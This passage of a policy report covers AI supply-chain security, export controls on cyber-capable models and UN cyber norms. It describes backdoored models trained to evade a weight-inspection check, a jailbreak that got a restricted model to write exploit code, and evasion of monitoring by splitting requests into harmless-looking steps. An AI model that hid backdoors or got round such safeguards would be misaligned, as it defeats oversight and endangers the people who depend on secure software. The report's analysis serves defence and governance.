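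Khilar's own method compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original, without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then trained backdoored models specifically to pass this check. The method failed on all of them, and their backdoors still worked every time. Publishing a detection method therefore carries some of the same risk as publishing a fixed test.

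Backdoors planted in pretraining may be especially hard to detect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) presents evidence that they can work through a model's normal internal mechanisms, in which case a detector that looks for unusual activity may miss them.

Inspection also has mathematical limits. Khilar summarises proofs that, for some types of neural network, whoever constructs the weights can hide a backdoor that no practical inspection will reveal. The proofs do not cover an outsider who can only poison data, so inspection may eventually catch poisoning through planted web pages, but a customer can't count on it to expose a dishonest supplier.

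### What each safeguard stops

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights changes the hash, so a customer can check for alterations by comparing the hash of a downloaded model with the one its developer published. An intruder who can replace the file on a website might replace the published hash too. A digital signature protects against this because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. In their 2023 guidelines, CISA and the NCSC advise developers to compute and share hashes or signatures as soon as training ends, and to protect the keys.

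Hashes also stop the attack through expired web addresses, because a replacement picture doesn't match the original's hash. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now use such checks. But the checks also reject pictures that someone has merely cropped or resized. For Wikipedia, the team recommended copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to undo bad edits.

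Provenance records list where data or a model came from and what people did to it afterwards. They let a developer favour sources it has reason to trust and trace problems later, though they don't prevent tampering. Hu and colleagues suggest giving anonymous web text less weight. The drawback is that much of what makes models useful comes from people nobody has vetted.

Checks on data give limited protection against poisoning. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, filters rejected 94.5 per cent of pages with planted comments, but also 92.8 per cent of pages with their original comments, so they were evidently discarding poor pages rather than recognising poison. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

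Access control protects a model's weights from theft and alteration. CISA and the NCSC recommend keeping sensitive code and data in separate environments and monitoring the query interface for attempts to extract the model. They also advise treating weights from other developers as untrusted code and opening them in isolation. The case for an international standard is that a developer may keep copies of a model in rented data centres in several countries, and a thief needs to breach only the least secure one. Governments that restrict model exports also have an interest in such a standard, since a stolen copy can be sent anywhere.

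None of this guarantees clean data, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to issue the command, and its owner can block unknown downloads or require a person to approve them.

### The G7's list of ingredients

When someone finds a flaw in a code library, companies need to know which of their products use that library. They can check a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the members' cyber agencies, published the minimum elements of an SBOM for AI. Italy and Germany led the work. The minimum elements consist of 50 fields in seven groups, which add to the fields of an ordinary SBOM.

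| Group | Fields | What they tell a user |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Author, version, author's signature, timestamp, name and version of the data format, name and version of the tool, generation context, dependency relationship | Who made the list, when and how, and which components include or derive from others |
| System (9) | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input and output properties, intended application area | What the product contains, where data goes, and whether the producer uses customers' data to improve its models |
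| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input and output properties, training properties, licence, external references | Exactly which model is inside, how its producer trained it, its known limits, and any earlier model it derives from |
| Datasets (10) | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence | What the data is, who collected it and how, and whether it includes personal or secret material |
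| Infrastructure (2) | Software, hardware | What the system needs to run, with a link to a separate list of hardware parts |
| Security (4) | Controls, compliance, policy information, vulnerability references | What protections and certificates exist, and where to find known flaws |
| Performance (2) | Security metrics, operational indicators | How well the system resists manipulation, and figures such as uptime |

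Some fields are much easier for a customer to check than others. A customer can check directly whether a hash matches, but has to rely on the author's honesty for a description of how a dataset was collected. A robustness score depends on the test used. The author may write "unknown" for some fields, including the model's hash and version.

None of the 50 fields is specifically for recording which dataset went into which model. If a product contains three models, the author has to match datasets to models in a description or through the dependency field, where software may not find the information. The working group also considered a field for how much a system can do without human approval, but left it out, partly because countries may handle the question differently. That information would help to judge how much damage a compromised agent could do.

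### Tracing a poisoned dataset

Suppose researchers find that someone planted several thousand poisoned pages in version 3 of a popular text dataset, and the maintainers publish a warning with the dataset's identifier and hash.

A hospital uses an agent to sort referral letters. Its software searches the agent's SBOM for the dataset and finds no match, but the SBOM shows that the agent's model is a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model from another country. The original model's SBOM lists version 3 of the dataset. The hospital learns within minutes that it may be exposed, and it can restrict the agent's permissions, ask the supplier for tests, or switch to another model. Without these records, the hospital would have to ask its supplier, and the supplier would have to ask the original model's developer, who might not answer.

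The search can fail if the original developer described its data only as "public web pages", either to protect trade secrets or to avoid copyright claims. A search for the original model's hash will also miss every fine-tuned copy, because any change to the weights produces a new hash. The hospital will then find the connection only if whoever made the copy filled in the description honestly.

Signing a model does not protect against poisoned training data, because the developer signs the file after training on that data. The signature shows that the developer made the model and that nobody has altered it since. A hospital that assumes a signed model is safe would be worse off than one with no signature to rely on.

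The search also raises false alarms, because a developer may have filtered out the poisoned pages or removed their effect in post-training. A match is therefore a reason to test the model, but testing for an unknown trigger is difficult. The hospital also cannot simply install a patch, as it would for a code library.

The working group cautions that an SBOM is not sufficient and recommends connecting it to scanners and security advisories. Scanners for models are much less mature than those for ordinary software, so an SBOM is most useful today for the ordinary code around a model. Still, it takes little effort to start recording datasets before better scanners are available.

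### Who signed what, and whether anyone complies

The main international documents overlap in content and differ more in who endorses them. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the 2023 guidelines, which cover a system from design to operation. CISA and the NCSC put the main responsibility on suppliers, because customers usually lack the knowledge or access to judge a component. A supplier that can't remove a risk should tell its customers about it.

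In May 2025, American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued narrower guidance on data security. It advises organisations to track where their data comes from, verify it with hashes and sign it digitally. It has fewer signatories than the 2023 guidelines but gives data teams more specific tasks.

In January 2025, Britain also published a voluntary code of practice on AI security, with 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards body with members from around the world, based a technical specification on the code that April and later a European standard. A standard sets out requirements an auditor can check, so a hospital in any country can write it into a contract. It is not binding until a contract or law refers to it.

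The G7's list is also voluntary. Parallel obligations in the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). Companies that sell in Europe may then have to fill in many of the same fields, and could give the same records to customers elsewhere. That would probably increase uptake of the list more than further endorsements would.

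Governments have been quick to endorse such documents. In July 2026, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* updated the SBOM fields for ordinary software. Agencies from India, Japan, South Korea and the Czech Republic were among the co-authors, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance*. The update also matters for AI because the code around a model needs an ordinary SBOM.

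Compliance with the G7's advice is harder to demonstrate. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, using the information on each model's page. The required structure was complete every time, but details specific to AI were often missing. Software can produce a valid form automatically, but it can't supply facts the developer never published. The study measures what developers disclose, which is not quite the same as whether they follow the advice.

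### Security or trade?

CISA and the NCSC advise organisations to obtain components from "verified" developers, but governments disagree about whether a supplier's nationality should count. Australia, for example, barred the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025 on security grounds.

People who favour such rules argue that technical checks can't settle the matter. If a supplier can hide a backdoor that no inspection will find, a buyer has to consider whether the supplier might want to or its government could order it to. Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for hidden censorship of sensitive political topics in Chinese models. For one of them, Qwen2.5, their method ranked the relevant prompts well above chance. The example shows that where a company works can affect what its models do, although censorship is not a backdoor for spies.

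Critics reply that nationality is a poor guide to most of the risks in this section. Anyone can post poisoned comments on pages that American, Chinese and French developers all crawl, and a trusted company can train on them without knowing. A ban also protects domestic companies from competition, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger. Countries with no large developer would lose the most, since cheap open-weight models are often their best option, and many of these are Chinese. They can run such a model on their own machines without an internet connection. This prevents it from sending data abroad, but it can still give bad advice.

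Both sides have a point, and the stakes of a particular use probably matter more than a general rule. A defence ministry has good reason to refuse a model from a rival state even without evidence of tampering, but a school translating letters to parents does not. For uses between these extremes, governments could publish the conditions a supplier must meet, such as signed files, a record of training data and access for outside testers, and apply them to domestic companies as well. If foreign suppliers can qualify by meeting the conditions, the rule is more likely to be about security than trade. It would also fit better with the UN norm that states should protect the integrity of supply chains. Such conditions would exclude some domestic companies too, because many developers on both sides of the dispute don't disclose their training data.

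## The case for keeping AI hacking tools from spreading

Common safeguards make AI systems harder to tamper with. Supporters of counter-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous tools from reaching more actors, also want fewer people to be able to carry out attacks. Training a frontier model takes more money, chips and expertise than almost any criminal group or small state has, so only a few companies can build the AI systems that are best at breaking into computers. If those companies and their governments control who uses these systems, everyone else is safer, including organizations such as hospitals that may not know the systems exist.

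Restricting access to an AI model that can hack helps even if it lasts only a few months, provided defenders get the model first and use the time to fix flaws. The advantage ends once an equally capable open-weight model appears. Defining a hacking tool is harder, because security researchers use much the same software as criminals. Governments ran into this problem over a decade ago.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

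The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe but not China. They agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) whose export each member should control. The lists are not legally binding, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. In December 2013 the members added controls relating to "intrusion software", roughly software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. European companies had been selling such software to governments that used it against dissidents.

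The members controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might then have needed a licence. In export law, "technology" includes know-how, which alarmed security researchers. If a researcher in Texas found a flaw in a German program, wrote an exploit to prove it and explained the exploit to the German company, the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The flaw would remain unfixed while the researcher waited for a licence. Companies that test their clients' networks by attacking them had similar worries.

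In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls. It received more than 200 comments, most of them critical, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. They also narrowed the control on software for operating intrusion tools to cover only software for commanding and controlling them.

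These exemptions depend on purpose, which is fairly clear when a researcher writes to a software maker but much less clear when someone uses an AI model. A program's maintainer and an attacker can both give the model the same code and ask it to find flaws.

### The Pall Mall Process

Export controls also do little about a government that buys spyware legally and then misuses it. In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, which brings together states, companies, researchers and campaigners to deal with commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, the hacking tools and services that companies sell, including spyware and knowledge of unfixed flaws. In April 2025 the process produced a voluntary code, which the UK government published as *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025).

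The code has four pillars. Under the accountability pillar, states commit to regulating how people develop, buy, sell and use these tools. They should license exports only to a specific user for a defined lawful purpose, and consider whether the buyer might use the tool for repression. They can also exclude irresponsible vendors from government contracts, and prosecute people who profit from misuse or restrict their travel. Under the precision pillar, governments should limit their own hacking to lawful needs such as investigating serious crime.

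Oversight means that officials record who authorised each use and a judge or another independent body can review it. States should also try to stop their hackers from selling their skills to irresponsible buyers after leaving government. Under transparency, states agree to define how they decide what to do with flaws they discover, and to look into "know your customer" rules for the vendors they buy from.

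Much of the code's wording is weak. Seventeen of the listed practices commit a state only to "exploring" opportunities to do something. Just over twenty states backed the code at first, most of them European. Israel, where NSO Group makes the Pegasus spyware, was not among them. Critics of the process usually object that the worst vendors, and the governments that host or hire them, can stay away. Britain and France have also consulted industry on what responsible companies should do, but the vendors that take part are probably not the most worrying ones.

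Supporters can reply that the governments behind the code are large customers. A vendor that wants to sell to the French or British police has a reason to turn down a worse client if it would lose those contracts by making the sale. This pressure is weak on vendors whose best customers have not joined the code.

It is doubtful whether the code covers general-purpose AI models. Its drafters had "cyber intrusion companies" in mind, and they mention AI mainly as likely to make intrusion tools more available and harder to regulate. A company that sells a model for writing letters and programs is not obviously one of these companies, even if the model can also find software flaws. The Wassenaar controls have a similar gap because they cover products "specially designed" or modified to work with intrusion software.

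However, the code defines proliferation as uncontrolled dissemination that significantly widens access to these tools. Releasing a model that writes working exploits for anyone who asks would have that effect, whatever else the model can do. States could reasonably read the code as covering such releases, but they would then have to decide what it requires of developers who publish model weights and have no customers to vet.

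### Mythos and Project Glasswing

The first big test of restricting a general-purpose model came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

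One of the flaws let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. That flaw had been there for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video component used in many programs, for 16 years. Automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

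Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. For many of the unfixed flaws, the company published only a hash of the details, so it could later prove what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime.

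Willison (2026), writing from outside the company, accepted the case for the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. It looked self-serving to some, since calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. The choice of partners also made sense, because a fix to Linux or a browser protects everyone who installs it, though organisations with their own software gain less.

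Anthropic later planned to add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026) reports that organisations in those countries, including some in health care, power and water, already had access before the US government intervened, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the expansion as still to come in July.

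### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners, while the public got Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access then returned in stages.

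| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The public | US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government acted after learning of their report.

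Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If that is right, the order took a tool for finding flaws away from Glasswing partners, while attackers could still get everything in the Amazon report from other models. Anthropic had an interest in this result. It also tested only what was in the report, so its tests don't show what a better jailbreak might have unlocked.

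The government explained the order in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified to Congress. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing institute. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since even strong safeguards may leave a risk that a government won't accept, but outsiders can't judge without a published evaluation.

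Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, had asked for such evidence on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked which tests Commerce had relied on, whether other available models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Any developer would need answers to these questions to avoid a similar order.

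On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 companies and agencies were approved, all based in the United States. Access now depended on a user's employer rather than nationality, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use the model but one at a French bank could not.

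Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research.

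OpenAI made a similar concession without being ordered to, limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had already set out a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release and help choose trusted partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau can restrict their models if they don't take part, which makes the scheme less voluntary than it looks.

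### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company it needs a licence because an export might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce does this in private "is-informed" letters, which, according to Just Security, it has regularly used to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

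The second ground fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gives Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Both grounds also require an export. Sending Anthropic's model weights to a laboratory in Paris would plainly be one. Under a rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a French employee in San Francisco can count too. But a customer in Paris who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as they transferred no technology or source code.

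Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the government could reply that giving customers access to a model amounts to releasing it, because they can train their own models on its answers. But the same regulations treat a compiled program more leniently than readable code, even though a skilled person can, with considerable work, turn the compiled program back into readable code. If sharing a compiled program isn't a deemed export despite that risk, giving access to a model probably isn't one just because customers could copy the model from its answers.

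Another theory is that a model's individual answers are the controlled technology. Lawfare notes that an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory would support controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The vote suggests many legislators thought Commerce lacked this power. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may not settle whether it has the power until it imposes such controls again.

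In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees a deeper mismatch between export law, which deals with things that cross borders, and hosted models, which people abroad can use without receiving the model itself. This is partly an advantage for counter-proliferation, because a company can cut off access to a hosted model in minutes, while a government can't recall a file or a missile part once it has left the country.

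### What became of the "trusted partners" plan

The order arrived three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian in France, and several of them wanted an exemption. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported on 16 June, in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, that delegates had discussed one with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. It would give a limited number of trusted partners access to American frontier models despite the ban on foreigners. The diplomats could not yet say whether the partners would be countries or companies.

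If a country qualifies as a partner, its government could choose which banks and hospitals get access, but it would be responsible if any of them leaked the model's findings. If companies qualify one by one, the US government or the developer chooses, and a country's largest firms may get access while its water suppliers do not.

Over lunch the next day, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were in Evian for the talks. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz also asked for close coordination with Washington, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

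The G7 leaders put little of this in writing. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information in light of frontier models, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. They did not mention trusted partners or promise anyone access. French President Emmanuel Macron described a broader agreement to build a platform where democracies would set common standards and share what they learn about security risks. He said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026) that ministers were to complete the work in September.

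The plan does not seem to have become a formal G7 scheme. Lutnick's letter of 26 June still used the phrase "trusted partners", but for organisations in the United States. Allies continued to negotiate with the companies. Anthropic offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of talks, but the EU lost the offer within days because of the order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the controls, the EU was still seeking access, although it already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, Axios reports.

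In October Anthropic replaced the invitation-only arrangement with a programme that security professionals can apply to. It has three levels of access, and Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing members to one called Specialized Access. For an allied company, applying is more predictable than waiting for a diplomatic deal, but access is not guaranteed because Commerce kept the power to withdraw it.

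### Checking users and watching what they do

A developer that wants to give a model to defenders but not attackers has to find out who its customers are. It can ask for company records, proof of a security job or a list of the systems a customer has permission to test. These checks are much easier to run on fifty large organisations than on millions of subscribers. The June order showed how badly nationality checks work at that scale.

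Checking the account holder may not be enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into their own tools, coding platforms and agents, which pass on requests automatically. Anthropic may know that a request came from an American software firm but not that an employee in another country typed it. A criminal can steal an approved account or work for a company that has one.

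So developers also monitor use. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Some requests are easy to judge, such as one to build a chain of exploits. Requests to find vulnerabilities are ambiguous because defenders do this every day, but the classifiers block them too. Anthropic also deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", someone who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches something of little use to an attacker. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers got only into this margin.

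The safety margin makes identity checks more useful, because a strict public filter hinders honest defenders, who can prove who they are to get a looser one. Monitoring may also catch an attacker who has passed the identity check. An attacker can still split an operation into steps that each look harmless, or use a less careful company's model for some of them.

It would also help if governments and developers agreed on how serious a jailbreak is before deciding whether to withdraw a model. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its four criteria are how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools (capability gain), how many different hacking tasks it works for (breadth), how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it.

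If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would score close to zero on capability gain. A jailbreak that anyone could find online and that unlocked most of Mythos 5's abilities with one simple prompt would score high on all four criteria. The companies drafting the scale would lose money from a withdrawal, so governments have good reason to score jailbreaks themselves or have an independent institute do it.

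#### Limits on distillation

Distillation copies a model through queries alone. Someone sends a strong model a huge number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Many developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling Claude.

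A distilled copy of a model may be weaker than the original, but its owner decides what safeguards it has. Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive by limiting the number of queries, looking for groups of accounts that systematically send similar questions, and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Each measure also burdens honest customers. A company that tests its product with a million automated queries may look much like a laboratory collecting training data, and customers who can't see a model's reasoning find it harder to spot mistakes. A laboratory can also spread its queries over many accounts or buy them through resellers, so developers would catch more distillation if they shared suspicious patterns with each other.

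Filtering out hacking requests does not fully prevent hacking ability from spreading. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its general skill at programming and reasoning, so someone who trained their own model only on its answers to ordinary programming questions would probably also make that model somewhat better at hacking. This is a serious argument for restricting access to the most capable models as a whole, but it also supports restricting nearly all their uses, and it is hard to see where a government that accepted it would stop.

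### The case of the excluded states

Governments without access to a restricted model can't prepare for the threat it poses. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, Macron argued that denying Mythos to Europe was itself dangerous, because governments need such tools to protect their energy, water, communications and health networks. In mid-June no European bank had access to Mythos, although security experts expected models like it to make attacks on banks more powerful. Rose and colleagues add that the European Union wanted the model partly to study what it could do. Regulators who can't test a model have to rely on its developer's description or on another government's.

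Defenders of restriction have a good case, because each new user is another account to steal and another organisation that might leak a list of unfixed flaws. Countries without Mythos also benefit from it, since Glasswing partners fix software used worldwide. A Spanish hospital gets the patch for its browser at about the same time as an American one. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the June measures as protecting both security and American leadership in AI, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

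But shared patches don't protect software that only one country or company uses, such as a bank's internal payment system or the controls of a local water plant. Nobody at Apple or the Linux Foundation will look for flaws there. The risk of leaks is also smaller than it would be with a physical weapon, since an allied cyber agency would send queries to a server in the United States, where the developer could monitor them and cut off access. That risk is a strong argument against giving out the weights, but a much weaker one against giving supervised access to the agencies that already handle their countries' most sensitive flaws.

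Chatham House also objects that shutting out allies shuts out their AI institutes, which leaves fewer people studying what the models can do and less trust to draw on in a shared crisis. This would hurt the United States too.

A trusted-partner scheme could leave countries outside the main alliances worse off. If the G7 had agreed on one, Japan and Germany would probably have joined early, while Kenya or Brazil might have had to wait, although criminals attack their hospitals too. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should help set the standards rather than have them imposed. Some countries outside the alliances could turn to Chinese open-weight models, which no American order can switch off. That would make them less dependent on Washington, but the models they used would also be outside any American scheme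 of identity checks and monitoring.

The same reaction is possible among allies. In Axios' report, a government affairs executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere described governments using American systems where they can and building their own where they can't. Cohere would profit from that, but Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, also expects the order to hurt the administration's own plan to export American AI. If a restriction encourages more countries to build or buy strong models elsewhere, Washington will eventually have fewer models it can restrict.

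The conflict is partly about predictability. Allies could plan around a narrow rule if they knew it in advance. Such a rule might, for example, allow access for a national cyber agency that lets the developer log its queries and reports any flaws it finds to the software's maker. The Pall Mall code already takes a similar approach, favouring exports to a specific user for a lawful purpose and warning against hindering legitimate security work. The June order gave allies no such rule and no notice. As long as Commerce can withdraw a model by private letter, a ministry that relies on one for its defence needs a second model ready, preferably from a developer in another country.

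## The case for extending the UN's cyber norms to AI

Restricting access to AI models doesn't constrain a government that already has a good one. Many diplomats and lawyers therefore want to limit what governments do with AI, and they argue that the limits already exist. All UN members have endorsed 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. The norms cover conduct, such as damaging another country's power grid, without specifying a technology. A state that damages the grid with an AI agent breaks the same norm as one that uses human hackers.

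Brazil made this argument in July 2026 at the first substantive session of the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on the subject. Its delegate said the norms had lasted through ten years of rapid change because their drafters focused on "actions rather than on specific technologies", according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* similarly concludes that states can deal with AI within frameworks that address behaviour and intent, without renegotiating them. This would also save time, because new text needs the agreement of every UN member, while a few states can start applying the existing text to AI at any time.

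### How the norms came about

Russia proposed the first General Assembly resolution on information technology and international security in 1998. From 2004 the Assembly set up a series of expert groups, each with members from a limited number of states. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, count six groups, four of which agreed on substantive reports. (ICT, short for information and communications technology, is the UN's term for what most people call cyber.)

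The 2015 group wrote the 11 norms and reaffirmed that international law applies in cyberspace. In *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, Hurel calls this a milestone. The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus the same year. Most of them are only a sentence or two long, so the main guide to applying them is the 2021 expert report, which explains what each one means in practice.

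Cuba still objects that the norms lack universal acceptance because many states had no seat in the expert groups. That complaint was fair in 2015, but two working groups open to every UN member have since reaffirmed the norms, as the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) recalled in its *EU Statement* (2026).

The second of these working groups met from 2021 to July 2025, and its members disagreed about AI. The EU and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority, while the United States and Israel thought detailed work on them fell outside the group's mandate, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*. The final report notes that AI models have made malicious operations easier to carry out, and members agreed that the security of AI systems and their training data matters. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity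 mechanism* found no concrete measures to address these concerns.

The working group's main achievement was to agree on a successor, the Global Mechanism. It works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years it holds a plenary session and meetings of two thematic groups, and in the fifth it holds a review conference. It decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that earlier groups reached agreement because their mandates were about to expire, a deadline that a permanent forum does not have.

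The forum also has trouble getting technical advice. This matters for AI, since companies and researchers know far more about it than most foreign ministries do. States blocked 50 of the first 92 organisations that applied to take part. Any state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Italy told the July session that its statement had drawn on contributions from four organisations Russia had objected to.

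### What each norm would mean for AI

Diplomats refer to the norms by letter. The wording does not mention AI, so the two right-hand columns below are interpretations, not agreed UN text.

| Norm | What states should do | When AI is the tool | When an AI system is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cooperation | Work together to make ICT more secure and prevent harmful practices | Share findings on what models can do in an attack | Share tests and remedies for weaknesses in models |
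| B. Relevant information | Consider the full context of an incident, including how hard it is to trace | Remember that many different actors could have run the same agent | Check whether the system simply malfunctioned before calling it an attack |
| C. Use of territory | Not knowingly allow internationally wrongful acts from their territory | Act on a warning that a foreign agency is running an attack agent on local servers | Act on a warning that a foreign agency is using local servers to sabotage another state's AI systems |
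| D. Crime and terrorism | Exchange information and help each other prosecute | Preserve the prompts and logs that show how criminals used a model | Help find people who steal weights or poison data |
| E. Human rights | Respect human rights online, including privacy | Not use AI to break into dissidents' phones | Protect the personal data that AI systems hold |
| F. Sparing critical infrastructure | Not intentionally damage or impair it in breach of international law | Not send an agent to disable a hospital or power grid | Not hijack the AI that helps to run one |
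| G. Protecting critical infrastructure | Protect their own | Prepare essential services for faster attacks | Limit what agents in essential services can do, and keep a manual backup |
| H. Requests for help | Help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and act on requests to curb attacks from their own territory | Disconnect the servers that the agent uses | Help to restore a clean copy of the model |
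| I. Supply chains and tools | Take reasonable steps to protect supply chains, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions | Keep attack agents from spreading | Protect datasets and weights, and not plant backdoors |
| J. Vulnerabilities | Encourage responsible reporting and share remedies | Get flaws that AI finds to the people who can fix them | Create ways to report weaknesses in models |
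| K. Emergency teams | Not harm other states' emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks | Keep attack agents out of these teams' systems | Not tamper with the AI that these teams rely on |

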